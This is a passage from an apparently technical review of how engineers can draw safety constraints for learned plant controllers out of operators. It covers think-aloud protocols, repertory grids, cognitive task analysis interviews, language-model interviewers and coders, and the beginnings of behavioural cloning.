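The setting also matters, because people hold back thoughts when others can hear them. A doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. Adriaan de Groot avoided this problem in his studies of chess by giving experts positions from unfamiliar games and asking them to think aloud while choosing a move, with no opponent in the room. For operators, the equivalent is usually a simulator. Umbers (1976), in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, recorded the controllers of a regional gas grid at work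 and on a simulator, and found that they behaved similarly in the two settings, with slight changes to cope with a harder version of the task.

The researcher then transcribes the recording, divides it into short phrases and gives each phrase a code from a fixed list. A second person should code the same transcript to see whether the two agree. Next, the researcher looks for recurring sequences of codes and writes each one as a routine, like a small computer program. Writing the routines requires a separate analysis of the ways someone could do the task, because the transcript will omit some steps. Finally, the researcher checks the routines against other evidence, such as the logged control actions or a new transcript.

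### Five furnaces and a half-hourly limit

John Beishon studied a worker who ran three bakery ovens and then, Bainbridge recalls, organised a study of power control at a steelworks. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974), which came out of the steelworks study, is one of the most detailed accounts of how a plant operator thinks.

The electricity board limited how much electricity the works could use in each half-hour, with severe financial penalties for using more. Bainbridge gives the limit as 50 MW for the half-hour as a whole. Five furnaces shared this power, and each went through a series of steelmaking stages that took about five hours in total. Some stages needed a large amount of power, others between a sixth and a third as much, and some none. The operator could set a furnace to 0, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what its stage required. Cutting the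 power affected the quality of the steel in some stages but not in others. Unused power meant less steel, so the operator tried to get close to the limit without exceeding it.

Suppose the furnaces may average at most 50 MW over the half-hour, and they start it by drawing 60 MW. If a furnace drawing 20 MW will finish its stage after 15 minutes and then need no power, the total will fall to 40 MW for the remaining 15 minutes and the average will be exactly 50 MW. The operator should therefore leave the power alone, although an operator who looked only at the current figure would cut it.

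Experienced operators and university students ran a simulation of the furnaces while a computer logged the displays and controls once a minute. The log was not very informative. Operators made only nine or ten control actions an hour, and measures of control behaviour showed little difference between the two groups. The researchers therefore asked people to think aloud. Bainbridge divided the transcripts into phrases and coded them by subject:

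| Subject | Codes |
|---|---|
| Total power | present rate of use; amount used so far and time in the half-hour; predicted use; comment on use and whether to act |
| Control actions | choosing an action; making it |
| Individual furnaces | name and current stage; a detail of that stage; predicted next stage; predicted detail of it |
| Other | general comment |

She then grouped neighbouring phrases about the same thing. If an operator said "C's on oxidation" and then "that'll be off in ten minutes" (an invented example), the two phrases would go together because "that" refers to furnace C. She drew a flow diagram for each group, including the unspoken steps the operator must have taken to say what came next. For example, an operator who says that power use will drop at ten past must already have worked out when a stage will end and what the next stage needs. About a dozen routines accounted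 for most of the phrases.

The routines formed two main activities. When power use was within their tolerance, operators reviewed the furnaces, noting each one's current stage, some details of it and the next stage. If a coming change would alter power use significantly, they predicted the new total. If that total was unacceptable, they decided in advance how to respond. After the review, they chatted with the experimenter until something changed.

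When power use was outside the tolerance, the operator chose a control action. They first checked whether an upcoming stage change would correct the error by itself. If not, they used priority rules to choose which furnace to adjust. They rechecked total power after each part of either activity and switched between the two if necessary.

Experienced operators kept in mind the next event that would matter and the next action they would take, so they rarely had to work out a response from scratch. The students at first reacted to errors, and only slowly learned to anticipate events. The students also reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped furnaces that were at the same stage.

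Bainbridge also notes that only the protocols could explain some mistakes. For example, an operator might plan to change the power when one furnace changed stage, fail to revise the plan after a different furnace changed first, and then make an adjustment that was no longer necessary. Someone who studied only the log might have taken the adjustment for a deliberate precaution and turned it into a constraint.

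However, the transcripts contained very few phrases about strategy. Operators said what they were looking at and what they expected, but hardly ever why they moved from one activity to the other. Bainbridge had to infer the reasons by listing every transition between activities and searching by trial and error for the smallest set of variables that accounted for them all. The resulting strategy fits what operators did, but it is her theory, and a different set of variables might fit equally well.

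Operators also said that a change was necessary, or how large it should be, but rarely explained why. Earlier researchers had found the same with other slow processes. Some operators did calculate the effect of an action in kilowatt-hours, but Bainbridge suggests that people make many such decisions by habit and so have no reasoning to report.

For a constraint, the most useful finding is the list of things the operators kept track of. It shows that the right condition concerns the whole half-hour:

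$$E(t)+\int_t^{T}\hat P(\tau)\,d\tau\ \le\ E_{\max}$$

Here $E(t)$ is the energy used since the half-hour began, $T$ is the time at which it ends, $\hat P(\tau)$ is the predicted power at a later time $\tau$, and $E_{\max}$ is the allowance. A shield could enforce this condition only if it had data on each furnace's stage and a rough estimate of when that stage would end. An engineer who heard an operator say "keep it under fifty" might instead write a constraint that caps power at every moment, which would block the good plan in the example above.

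This study is weaker evidence about unwritten limits, because the electricity board had set the main limit and everyone knew it. The priority rules are more useful to an engineer. An operator who always avoids cutting power at a certain stage may be protecting the steel, and a controller trained only on the electricity bill would get no training signal to avoid those cuts.

### How much skilled operators say

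Other studies also found that process operators think ahead, though how much varied with the job. Umbers classified the purposeful activity in the gas-grid controllers' protocols and found that 88 per cent of it was predicting and deciding. For engineers on the electricity grid in the same region, the figure was 32 per cent, so a researcher can't assume that the kind of thinking that dominates in one control room will dominate in another.

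Jens Rasmussen had less success with operators who were starting up power stations. He reports in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976) that the operators mostly described the state of the plant and their tasks, and said very little about how they had arrived at those descriptions. They rarely quoted an instrument reading except to compare it with a prescribed value. They treated readings as signs of a general condition, such as whether the plant was normal or ready for the next step. They also mentioned very little planning and seemed to know where to look next.

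Rasmussen thought it more likely that much of the operators' thinking could not be put into words than that they had found it hard to keep talking for long periods. He thought their attention was probably guided by a "process feel", an unconscious model of how the plant behaves. He also noticed that operators kept up with events through convenient secondary signals, such as the click of a relay. A learned controller that receives only the official instrument readings may therefore lack the signal that the operator relies on.

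The operators gave more detail when an unfamiliar task came up. Rasmussen could not collect enough of these episodes during normal operation, so he turned to electronics technicians looking for faults. He and a colleague analysed 40 of their protocols, which described the reasoning much more fully. When measuring was unpleasant or risky, the technicians thought carefully about how the equipment worked. In the workshop, they took many quick measurements and judged each one separately, even when more thought would have found the fault sooner.

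Rasmussen concluded that protocols from process operators are usually only an intermittent guide to what the operators are doing. Ericsson and Simon sound much more hopeful in their 1998 article, where they report that experts who think aloud do describe planning, evaluation and reasoning. The results probably differ because of the tasks. A chess expert facing an unfamiliar position has to think, but an operator who has started the same power station many times may not. Both results fit Ericsson and Simon's model, in which practised steps drop out of short-term memory.

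This suggests recording operators while they work on unusual problems instead of during ordinary shifts. But operators say less under a heavy load, so the transcript may have the least detail for the most dangerous minutes of a simulated emergency.

### The question about three cases

The American clinical psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955 as part of his theory of personality. He thought of people as scientists who try to anticipate events using two-ended distinctions, which he called constructs. For instance, a client might sort acquaintances into those who judge and those who accept, without ever having put the distinction into words. Gaines and Shaw write in *Knowledge Acquisition Tools based on Personal Construct Psychology* that Kelly designed the grid to get past clients' defences by having them compare important people in their lives.

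To use the method in a control room, the interviewer collects situations that the operator knows well, picks three, and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. The answer gives a scale with two ends, and the operator rates every situation on it. The interviewer then repeats this with another three, and the operator never has to state a rule.

Here is an illustrative grid for a waterworks. The interviewer has asked about a pump trip (an automatic shutdown of the pump), a surge in demand and a clogging filter. The operator answers that the first two happen suddenly, whereas a filter clogs gradually. Further questions produce two more distinctions:

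| Distinction, rated from 1 to 5 | Pump trip | Filter clogging | Sensor drift | Demand surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (1) to sudden (5) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Shows on one instrument (1) to shows on many (5) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Can wait (1) to needs action at once (5) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

To compare two situations, the interviewer adds up the differences between their ratings:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_k |r_{ak}-r_{bk}|$$

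Here $r_{ak}$ is the rating of situation $a$ on distinction $k$. The pump trip and the demand surge differ by $1+0+1=2$. Filter clogging and sensor drift differ by $0+2+1=3$. The pump trip and sensor drift differ by $4+3+4=11$ out of a possible 12.

A small difference between two situations means that the operator either treats them as nearly the same or has not yet mentioned what separates them. A clogging filter and a drifting sensor can both appear as a slowly falling flow reading, but the flow itself falls only when the filter is clogging. A controller that confused the two might speed up a pump that was working normally, so the interviewer asks what tells them apart. The operator might reply that the pressure drop across a filter rises as it clogs.

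Suppose the operator rates the four situations on this new distinction, from 1 for no rise in the pressure drop to 5 for a clear rise. The pump trip gets 1, clogging 5, drift 1 and the surge 4. The difference between clogging and drift goes up from 3 to 7, and the difference between the trip and the surge goes up from 2 to 5. The engineer now has a measurable variable that the operator had not thought to mention.

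The same calculation works on the rows. In the original grid, the ratings for "sudden" and "needs action at once" differ by a total of only 1. The interviewer can therefore ask for a situation where one applies without the other, such as a fault that develops slowly but needs an immediate response. This is a good way to find a rare hazard because the operator has to search their memory for an exception to the pattern in their ratings.

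### Software for repertory grids

A person can do all this on paper, as Boose's book *Expertise transfer for expert system design* points out, but calculating the comparisons during an interview is tedious, and the interviewer's views can influence the answers. In the late 1970s, Mildred Shaw wrote programs that collected the ratings, calculated the differences immediately and prompted for a new distinction or case when two looked alike. Her FOCUS program also rearranged the finished grid to put similar rows and columns together.

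Gaines and Shaw illustrate this with a geographer who rated 12 methods of drawing maps from scattered measurements on 18 distinctions. FOCUS placed three versions of kriging, a statistical method for estimating values between measured points, close together. It also showed that the geographer used "incorporates a geologic model" in almost the same way as "qualitative and quantitative". The expert can then say whether these groupings are real or something is missing.

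*Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* (Boose, 1984) describes the Expertise Transfer System, which interviewed experts without a knowledge engineer and turned their answers into a first working expert system in about two hours. The interviews could also reveal conflicts in an expert's methods. Its successor, AQUINAS, let experts arrange tasks, cases and distinctions in hierarchies, because a single flat table could not represent a complicated subject. Gaines mentions WebGrid-II, a later version of the grid software that ran in a web browser.

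Two hours is very fast compared with XCON, but a prototype is far from a finished system, and its speed of development isn't evidence that its rules were right. Gaines and Shaw tested their approach with accountants and accounting students, and report that Boose succeeded in a wide range of industrial projects. A fairer test is how much the grid yields compared with other methods, which the next section covers.

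Some programs also derive rules from a grid. Gaines and Shaw demonstrate their program, Induct, on 14 typical clients of an optician. One rule prescribes soft lenses for clients who have normal tear production and no astigmatism. It applies to five clients and is right for four of them. Those four are the only clients with soft lenses, and five clients picked at random would include all four only about once in 200 tries. Induct adds an exception for the fifth client, who is older and short-sighted and should have no lenses.

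That exception depends on a single client. If the expert had left that client out, the program would have found a soft-lens rule that fit every client listed. The same could easily happen with a plant. If nobody lists last decade's frozen intake pipe as a situation, no analysis of the grid will produce a constraint about it.

Grids also help when operators disagree. Gaines and Shaw have several experts rate the same cases, then compare the ratings. Two people may use the same word for different distinctions or different words for the same one. Suppose one shift calls a reactor "unstable" when its pressure swings, and another when its contents foam. Both shifts would find a constraint against unstable operation acceptable, but each would expect the controller to avoid something different. Comparing their ratings of the same ten incidents would probably reveal the difference before anyone wrote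 the constraint.

Another technique, laddering, adds "why" and "how" questions to the grid. An interviewer might ask why it matters that a fault is gradual and learn that a gradual fault leaves time to send someone to look. Boose included a laddering tool in the Expertise Transfer System. Ericsson and Simon's argument is a reason for caution, because people may construct such explanations when asked. But a proposed reason gives an engineer more to check against the plant than a rating alone does.

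### The numbers and cases still missing

After the waterworks interview, an engineer could draft a constraint that if the flow reading falls while the pressure drop across the filter stays steady, the controller must not speed up the pump based on that reading alone. The grid provides the two variables and the distinction between them, but not how far the flow reading must fall, how much the pressure drop can vary and still count as steady, or how long the controller should wait before deciding. The operator's ratings can't provide these values, because a rating of 4 is not a pressure measurement and a second operator might rate the same event 3.

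A protocol can supply some of these numbers if the engineer matches the recording to the plant's log. If an operator says "that's getting a bit high" at 14:07, the log gives the pressure at that moment, and several such remarks give a range. The recording also shows how long the operator waited after opening a valve before trying something else. These figures reflect when the operator becomes concerned, which may be well before the equipment is in danger. They could serve as a soft constraint or a warning, but a hard limit needs evidence about the equipment.

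Both methods work poorly for events that an operator has seen only once or twice. A protocol covers only what happens during the recording, and a simulator can present only the faults that its designers thought of. The grid can include a rare event, since the operator only has to remember it, but it reduces the event to a column of ratings, which leaves out the order in which the signs appeared and what the operator first mistook them for.

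## Asking operators to reconstruct difficult incidents

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for describing the judgements behind skilled work. Interviewers can use it to recover the story of a rare event, which a repertory grid leaves out. In its best-known form, the critical decision method, an expert retells one hard incident several times, guided by set questions.

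### From tasks to decisions

*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) dates the phrase "cognitive task analysis" to the late 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work and leaving people with the parts that needed judgement. Older forms of task analysis recorded visible actions, such as opening a valve, but not the thinking behind them. In a military example from *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 1993), designers may learn that an operator's task is to protect an aircraft from threats, but they seldom hear about the decision itself, which involves weighing the timing of the nearest threats against that of the nearest friendly interceptor.

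Researchers in this tradition blame the failed interviews of the 1980s on asking for general rules, so they ask operators about specific incidents instead. An operator who describes what happened on one night doesn't have to generalise, and the interviewer can ask about each moment in turn. This fits Ericsson and Simon's advice, except that the incident may be years old.

Much of what follows comes from people who developed these methods. Gary Klein founded the company that developed the critical decision method, and Laura Militello joined it in 1991.

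### The critical decision method

Klein and his colleagues developed the method in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. In one well-known interview, a lieutenant described leading his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense, but when questioned, he recalled that the room was too hot for a small fire, that the fire was oddly quiet, and that water had little effect on it. He had noticed that these signs didn't fit together but couldn't tell why, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed and the floor was muffling the noise.

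An invented example shows how an interviewer could use the method to find a constraint. At a waterworks, river water flows through a screen into a well, and a pump draws it out. On cold, clear, windy nights, fine ice crystals called frazil can form in the river and clog the screen. Engineers are about to let a learned controller set the pump's speed.

**Choosing the incident.** The interviewer asks the operator for a decision she made herself, where her judgement made a difference and a less experienced person might have got it wrong. She picks a night when ice blocked the screen and tells the story without interruption.

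**Building a timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back to the operator so she can correct it, and together they write down the events and the points where she could have acted differently. In a control room, the interviewer can also check her times and readings against the control trace, which is an advantage over reconstructing a house fire.

| Time | What happened | What the operator did |
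|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Flow fell slightly below target | Waited |
| 02:25 | The well was falling but the river was steady | Suspected ice on the screen |
| 02:30 | The well was still falling | Slowed the pump |
| 03:40 | The well had recovered | Began to raise the speed in small steps |

**Probing for cues and goals.** The interviewer goes back over each decision and asks the operator what she saw or heard, how she interpreted it, what she wanted to achieve and what else she considered. She says she suspected ice because the water was near freezing and the sky was clear. She slowed the pump to keep it from drawing in air if the water level in the well fell too far. She could do this because the town's storage tank was nearly full.

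The interviewer can also ask what-if questions about the incident. If the river had been at 6 °C, the operator says, she would have suspected weed and sent someone to look. If the storage tank had been nearly empty, she would have opened the second intake before slowing the pump. She thinks a new operator would probably have sped the pump up because the flow was below target. A controller rewarded for meeting the flow target might do the same, which would empty the well faster.

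The engineer can now draft a constraint:

$$\text{if } T\le T_0 \text{ and } h_{\text{river}}-h_{\text{well}}\ge \Delta_0,\quad \text{then } u_{t+1}\le u_t$$

Here $T$ is the water temperature, the two $h$ terms are water levels, and $u_t$ is the pump speed at step $t$. The engineer still has to set the thresholds $T_0$ and $\Delta_0$ from old control traces and the pump's specification. The draft only prevents the controller from speeding up the pump, but the operator slowed it, so the engineer may need another constraint based on the lowest safe level in the well.

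The what-if answers are most useful for identifying the conditions under which a rule stops applying. Expert systems often left these conditions out. The answers are also the least certain part of the interview, because the operator is predicting what she would do instead of remembering what she did. An engineer can test some of these predictions in a simulator.

Militello cites studies in which people described the same incident in the same way three and five months after the first interview. That shows the accounts are stable, although someone can repeat a false memory just as consistently. Research with nurses provides better evidence, because a separate group of nurses judged the findings from critical decision interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. The findings also included skills that were missing from existing training materials. But nurses who share a mistaken belief would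 also approve findings that repeat it, and Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication in reports given after a task. The control trace can expose errors in the operator's account of what happened, but it can't show whether the operator thought of ice at 02:25 or worked it out the next morning.

### Coding the transcript

An interview of up to two hours produces a long transcript, and the analyst has to separate what the expert observed from what they did or expected. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published an example in 1989, in which a fire commander works out how to fight a fire in a building. Robert Hoffman and Gavan Lintern adapted it in *Eliciting and Representing the Knowledge of Experts* (2006). The commander's statements, in paraphrase, include these:

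| Statement | Code | Possible use in a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It is 70 degrees and getting hotter | Cue | A variable to measure |
| Have the first truck's crew open the roof | Action | A command to require, limit or forbid |
| One supply line probably won't give us enough water | Anticipation | A prediction to check against data |
| Unless we check the fire quickly, look for other water sources | Contingency | A condition that switches a rule on or off |

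The last column is an addition for control systems. The original researchers wanted to understand decisions and improve training.

Coding the operator's account keeps an engineer from turning every statement into a rule. "I slowed the pump" describes what she did on one night. It becomes a candidate constraint only when the analyst connects it to the cue that prompted it, the outcome she expected, and any contingency that would have changed her mind. If no cue is attached to an action, the analyst has reason to ask her again. As with think-aloud transcripts, two people should code the same passages separately. Militello cites several studies that measured agreement between coders.

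The sepsis project that Militello describes shows how much detail analysts can find in a single cue through careful coding. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can be hard to recognise early. A team at a children's hospital in Cincinnati interviewed 14 doctors and collected 23 incidents. At least two analysts extracted the cues from each incident, then met to agree on a list. Doctors often press on the skin and watch how quickly the colour returns, but they judged this in different ways, so the team made a separate inventory of the signs they used. An engineer who hears several operators say that a pump "sounds rough" should likewise list the signs each operator uses before choosing a sensor.

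### Shorter interviews and concept maps

The critical decision method takes practice. New interviewers struggle to get a useful incident from the expert, and some start probing before they have a clear timeline. In the 1990s the US Navy wanted a method its own instructors could use. Militello led a team that spent two and a half years developing applied cognitive task analysis, which consists of three simpler interviews.

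To make a task diagram, the expert divides a job into three to six steps and says which ones need difficult judgement. This takes about 20 minutes, and the interviewer uses the result to decide where to spend the rest of the time. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as noticing an anomaly, improvising, or compensating for misleading equipment. The questions about equipment are probably the most useful for finding constraints, since the answers may describe a sensor that reads wrongly in cold weather or a valve that sticks.

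In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario, on paper or in a simulator, and then explains how they understood each major event. The interviewer also asks where a less experienced person would go wrong. Several operators can face the same scenario, so their answers are easier to compare than memories of different incidents.

Militello tested the three methods with 23 graduate students who had never done cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Raters judged the material without knowing which group each student belonged to, and Militello concluded that the students had obtained relevant and accurate information about the experts' thinking. So a plant could train its own engineers to do these interviews. It is less clear whether they would find the rare, machine-specific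 limits, because the raters judged relevance and accuracy without a complete list of what the experts knew.

Concept mapping, which Joseph Novak developed at Cornell University in the 1970s, produces a diagram instead of a story. The expert names concepts, and a facilitator writes them in boxes and joins them with labelled arrows. Each linked pair forms a statement the expert can correct. For the waterworks, the map might include "frazil ice blocks the screen", "a blocked screen lowers the well" and "a low well lets air into the pump".

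Such a chain records the reason for a constraint, which MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did not. If the waterworks later fits a heated screen, an engineer can see which link has changed and review the constraint. However, a map has no natural place for timing. The link "a blocked screen lowers the well" doesn't show whether the level takes five minutes or five hours to drop, and a controller needs that information.

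### How much the methods yield

In *The Problem of Extracting the Knowledge of Experts from the Perspective of Experimental Psychology* (1987), Hoffman compared elicitation methods on two jobs, interpreting aerial photographs and planning military airlifts. Nigel Shadbolt, Mike Burton and their colleagues ran a series of trials in Britain, mostly on classification tasks such as identifying rocks and glacial landforms.

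The common measure was the number of informative propositions per task minute:

$$\text{yield}=\frac{\text{number of informative propositions}}{\text{task minutes}}$$

A proposition is a single statement, such as "frazil ice forms on clear nights". Hoffman counted a proposition as informative if it added to the record he had already compiled from documents. Thinking aloud and unstructured interviews yielded less than one informative proposition per minute. Structured interviews yielded between one and two, as did tough cases, in which the expert works on an unusually difficult example.

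In 90 minutes, thinking aloud would produce 45 new propositions at 0.5 per minute, while a structured interview would produce 135 at 1.5 per minute. The difference matters when a plant can spare an operator for only one afternoon, and it supports the view that poor questions caused part of the bottleneck of the 1980s. Shadbolt and Burton also found that card sorting and laddering, both close relatives of the repertory grid, compared well with interviews, while thinking aloud was slow for what it produced.

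An engineer can learn less about constraints from these trials. The measure scores true and false statements equally. It also ignores importance, so 135 details about shift paperwork would score higher than 45 statements that included the speed at which vibration destroys a pump. Almost any method would score well at a plant with poor manuals, because nearly everything the operators said would be new.

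The choice of tasks also matters. Someone identifying a rock has the whole problem in front of them, and it doesn't change while they think. Bainbridge's steelworks study might have scored poorly on propositions per minute because operators repeated many observations, but its transcripts showed when they looked ahead and what they expected. A better trial for control systems would use a simulated plant whose dangerous limits the researchers already know. They could count how many of those limits each method finds and how many false ones it adds.

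### Training as a test

If cognitive task analysis finds real expertise, novices who learn from its results should perform better. Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined studies of such training in *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training* (2013) and found an average effect, measured as Hedges's $g$, of 0.87:

$$g=J\,\frac{\bar x_{1}-\bar x_{2}}{s}$$

Here $\bar x_1$ is the average score of people whose training used cognitive task analysis, $\bar x_2$ is the average for the comparison group, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of their scores, and $J$ is a small correction for limited sample sizes. A $g$ of 0.87 is a large effect for training. If scores follow a bell curve, it means the average person in the first group scored higher than about 81 per cent of the comparison group.

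The training results are good evidence that the interviews collect something useful, but the effect varied with the method and the setting. New training materials may also be clearer than the old ones or include more practice, and a comparison with an ordinary course can't always separate these benefits from those of the expert's knowledge. Course designers can also choose the parts of an interview that are easiest to teach, whereas a missing constraint may be the one the expert found hardest to explain.

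The Cincinnati project turned its interviews into simulated cases. The team packed a mannequin's hands and feet in ice, for example, to reproduce the cold limbs of a child with poor circulation. In a trial, 18 doctors recognised sepsis in only 19 of 54 simulations. Experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are also compatible with no difference. NDMA's *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), a collection of case studies from a practitioners' association, calls this result compelling evidence, which is too strong. The hospital has kept using the scenarios for years, and its staff say that residents have improved, though nobody ran a controlled test of that.

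### Control rooms and departing experts

Field studies in control rooms are fewer and have mostly aimed at training and display design. In the nuclear monitoring study discussed earlier, researchers both watched and interviewed operators. They saw operators leave a chart recorder's door open as a reminder to watch it, and change an alarm's set point so it would go off when a slow operation reached a certain stage. An operator might not think to mention such habits in an interview. These habits also matter for constraints, because an engineer who copied alarm settings from the control system might mistake an operator's temporary reminder for a safety limit.

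In *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators* (2010), Frank Greitzer and colleagues analysed transcripts of operators' conversations during training scenarios. They marked where operators noticed a sign, understood what it meant, predicted what would follow or seemed to run through a possible action in their heads. An engineer could mark transcripts the same way to find where operators rely on a prediction that the controller cannot make. The study doesn't establish whether the operators' predictions were right.

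The evidence from process plants is thinner. NDMA reports that a petrochemical company trained some of its engineers in applied cognitive task analysis to interview one another. The project involved 32 people and produced tables of difficult judgements and a guide to the method. The company reported better communication with junior staff but gave no measurements. Practitioners submitted the case studies themselves, so failures were unlikely to appear.

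Electric utilities took up these methods because many of their experts were about to retire. In the early 2000s the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, sponsored a project to preserve the experts' knowledge. Hoffman and Lewis Hanes discussed the problem in *The Boiled Frog Problem* (2003), whose title refers to a loss too gradual for managers to react to. The project's guidance covered how to identify people with valuable, undocumented knowledge before choosing a way to record it. The same order makes sense for learned controllers, because interviewing every operator about every task would take too long. An engineer can start with the decisions the controller will take over and find the operators who have made them during difficult incidents.

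### Hoffman and Lintern's case against the tacit-knowledge problem

After decades of this work, Hoffman and Lintern concluded that tacit knowledge was not a salient practical problem. They didn't claim that experts can readily explain everything they do. They argued that a project's success depends on how much support experts get in articulating what they know, through concrete cases, good probes, and a diagram or draft to correct, and rarely on whether some knowledge can never be put into words. On this view, an interviewer who hears "I just knew" should ask another question.

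The fire lieutenant is a good example because a sixth sense turned into three observations. NDMA also describes a landmine detection project that is relevant to sounds operators can't describe. Researchers observed two expert users of hand-held detectors and recorded them thinking aloud. James Staszewski, the psychologist who led the research, found that an expert worked out a buried object's shape from the places where the detector's tone started and stopped. After 15 hours of training in this technique, soldiers found 87 per cent of mines, up from about 15 to 17 per cent. The useful information was where the tone changed, which a person could teach and a machine could measure without anyone having to describe the tone itself.

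The weakness in Hoffman and Lintern's position is that interviewers can count only what experts tell them. If an expert leaves out a cue that nobody else knows about, the interview looks complete. A later section covers experiments that estimate the share of decisions experts omit. The interviewer's help also gives the expert more chances to construct a plausible explanation, as Clancey's account of expertise would predict.

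Their claim is stronger for training people than for constraining controllers, because trainees can use their eyes, ears and common sense on the job to fill many of the gaps in an incomplete description. The claim is still a useful corrective for engineers who give up after one bad interview and declare the knowledge tacit. It helps less in deciding when to stop asking, because there is no reliable sign that operators have described every important limit.

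### Interviews by language models

Skilled interviewers are scarce and transcripts take a long time to code, so researchers have tried using language models for both jobs. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a chatbot that interviews people about what new software must do. In simulated interviews, it obtained 60.94 per cent of the requirements fully and 12.76 per cent partly, and missed about a quarter. That may be a reasonable first draft for office software, where users will complain about a missing feature, but a missing constraint in a control system might cause no complaint until the equipment fails.

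*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that questioned simulated employees and recovered 94.9 per cent of the information. The researchers could calculate that figure because the simulation let them know what there was to find. But the simulation also removed much of the difficulty, because the employees' knowledge was already in a form that a program could state, whereas a real operator may not realise that a habit is worth mentioning.

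Studies with real people have mainly tested whether such interviews run smoothly. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a program that estimates a person's expertise from their answers and adjusts the depth of its questions. It interviewed 246 people about language models. Of the 149 who rated their own knowledge as basic or advanced, the program put 112 (75 per cent) in the category they had chosen. People sometimes misjudge their own expertise, so this shows agreement more than accuracy. Adjusting the depth of questions would be useful in a plant, where a veteran and a trainee need different ones. The program also runs on local models, so operators of critical infrastructure could use it without sending details of their systems' weaknesses to an outside company.

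*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes two studies in which people talked to a voice-based interviewer when it suited them. Most of the 66 records they submitted had the expected structure. According to the article, such interviewers may ask shallow follow-up questions, which would be a serious fault in a critical decision interview. In the waterworks example, almost everything useful came from asking again after an answer that sounded complete.

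*Expert Mind* (2026) proposes a system for the energy sector that would record experts thinking aloud and in structured interviews, then let colleagues search the material. The paper includes an evaluation plan but no results yet.

Models have done better at coding. In *What do you say?* (2025), a study of classroom interviews, researchers first agreed on codes among themselves and then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, apply them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

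$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.7 on most codes, including open-ended questions (0.82) and explanations (0.78). It failed on four codes, including "follow-up" and "reframing", and a person coded those four instead. Judging by their names, "follow-up" and "reframing" seem to depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Contingencies in an incident account may cause similar trouble, because an "unless" often refers to something the operator said several minutes before.

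The University of Minnesota Medical School's *LLM-Assisted Analysis Proves Promising for Qualitative Research* reports that language models greatly reduced analysis time in a study of nurses. The interviewed nurses compared lists of themes without knowing how each was made, and largely preferred the models' versions. They particularly liked one that a model had built from notes a person took during the interviews. Operators could check coded incidents in the same way, although they may prefer a clear summary that leaves out an awkward exception.

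Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) challenge interviewing most directly, in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil makes a maths mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to work out the experts' decision steps. They compared the resulting guide with a three-step guide that other researchers had written after cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors. Novices read one of the guides and replied to new mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. The model's guide narrowed the gap between novices and experts by about half a point more than the interview guide did.

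Cho and colleagues see this as evidence for Polanyi, since the model extracted knowledge from the experts' behaviour that the experts had not articulated. But the advantage was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's guide included an explicit instruction to acknowledge the pupil's effort, whereas in the interview guide encouragement was one option in a long list. The tutors may well have known that encouragement mattered, and a better-organised guide might have made that clear. Hoffman and Lintern could therefore read the same result as a failure of support.

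GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any of the conversations, and that guide worked about as well as the one based on the interviews. There is plenty of published advice on teaching maths, and models are trained on much of it. But nobody has published the speed at which a particular waterworks' pump starts to shake, so to learn it a model needs either the operator's words or a record of what the operator did.

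## Inferring limits from what operators do

Many control rooms already keep control traces, which are time-stamped records of the plant's state and the operator's actions. Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and Ivan Bratko, AI researchers who studied control skills in the 1980s and 1990s, thought these records were a better source of operators' expertise than interviews. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, argues that people perform many skills too fast to think about them. They usually know what they are trying to achieve but can't say how they do it, so an engineer should ask them to demonstrate the skill instead of explaining it. Researchers who now infer constraints from behaviour start from a similar premise. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown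 constraints*, write that in many settings human experts cannot formulate or even express the constraints they follow.

Sammut's argument is strongest for fast skills. He contrasts a fighter pilot, who has no time for conscious thought, with a 747 pilot, who has to plan ahead because the aircraft responds slowly. Most process plants respond more slowly than a 747, so their operators may be able to explain more of what they do than a fighter pilot could.

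### Copying a pilot

Behavioural cloning trains a controller to copy the actions in an operator's control traces. Michie coined the term, though others had tried the idea as early as 1964. In a well-known 1992 study, which Sammut describes, he and three colleagues applied the method to people flying a simulated aircraft. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, flying out, making two turns, lining up with the runway and landing. The simulator recorded the state of the aircraft whenever a pilot moved a control, which gave about 90,000 records.

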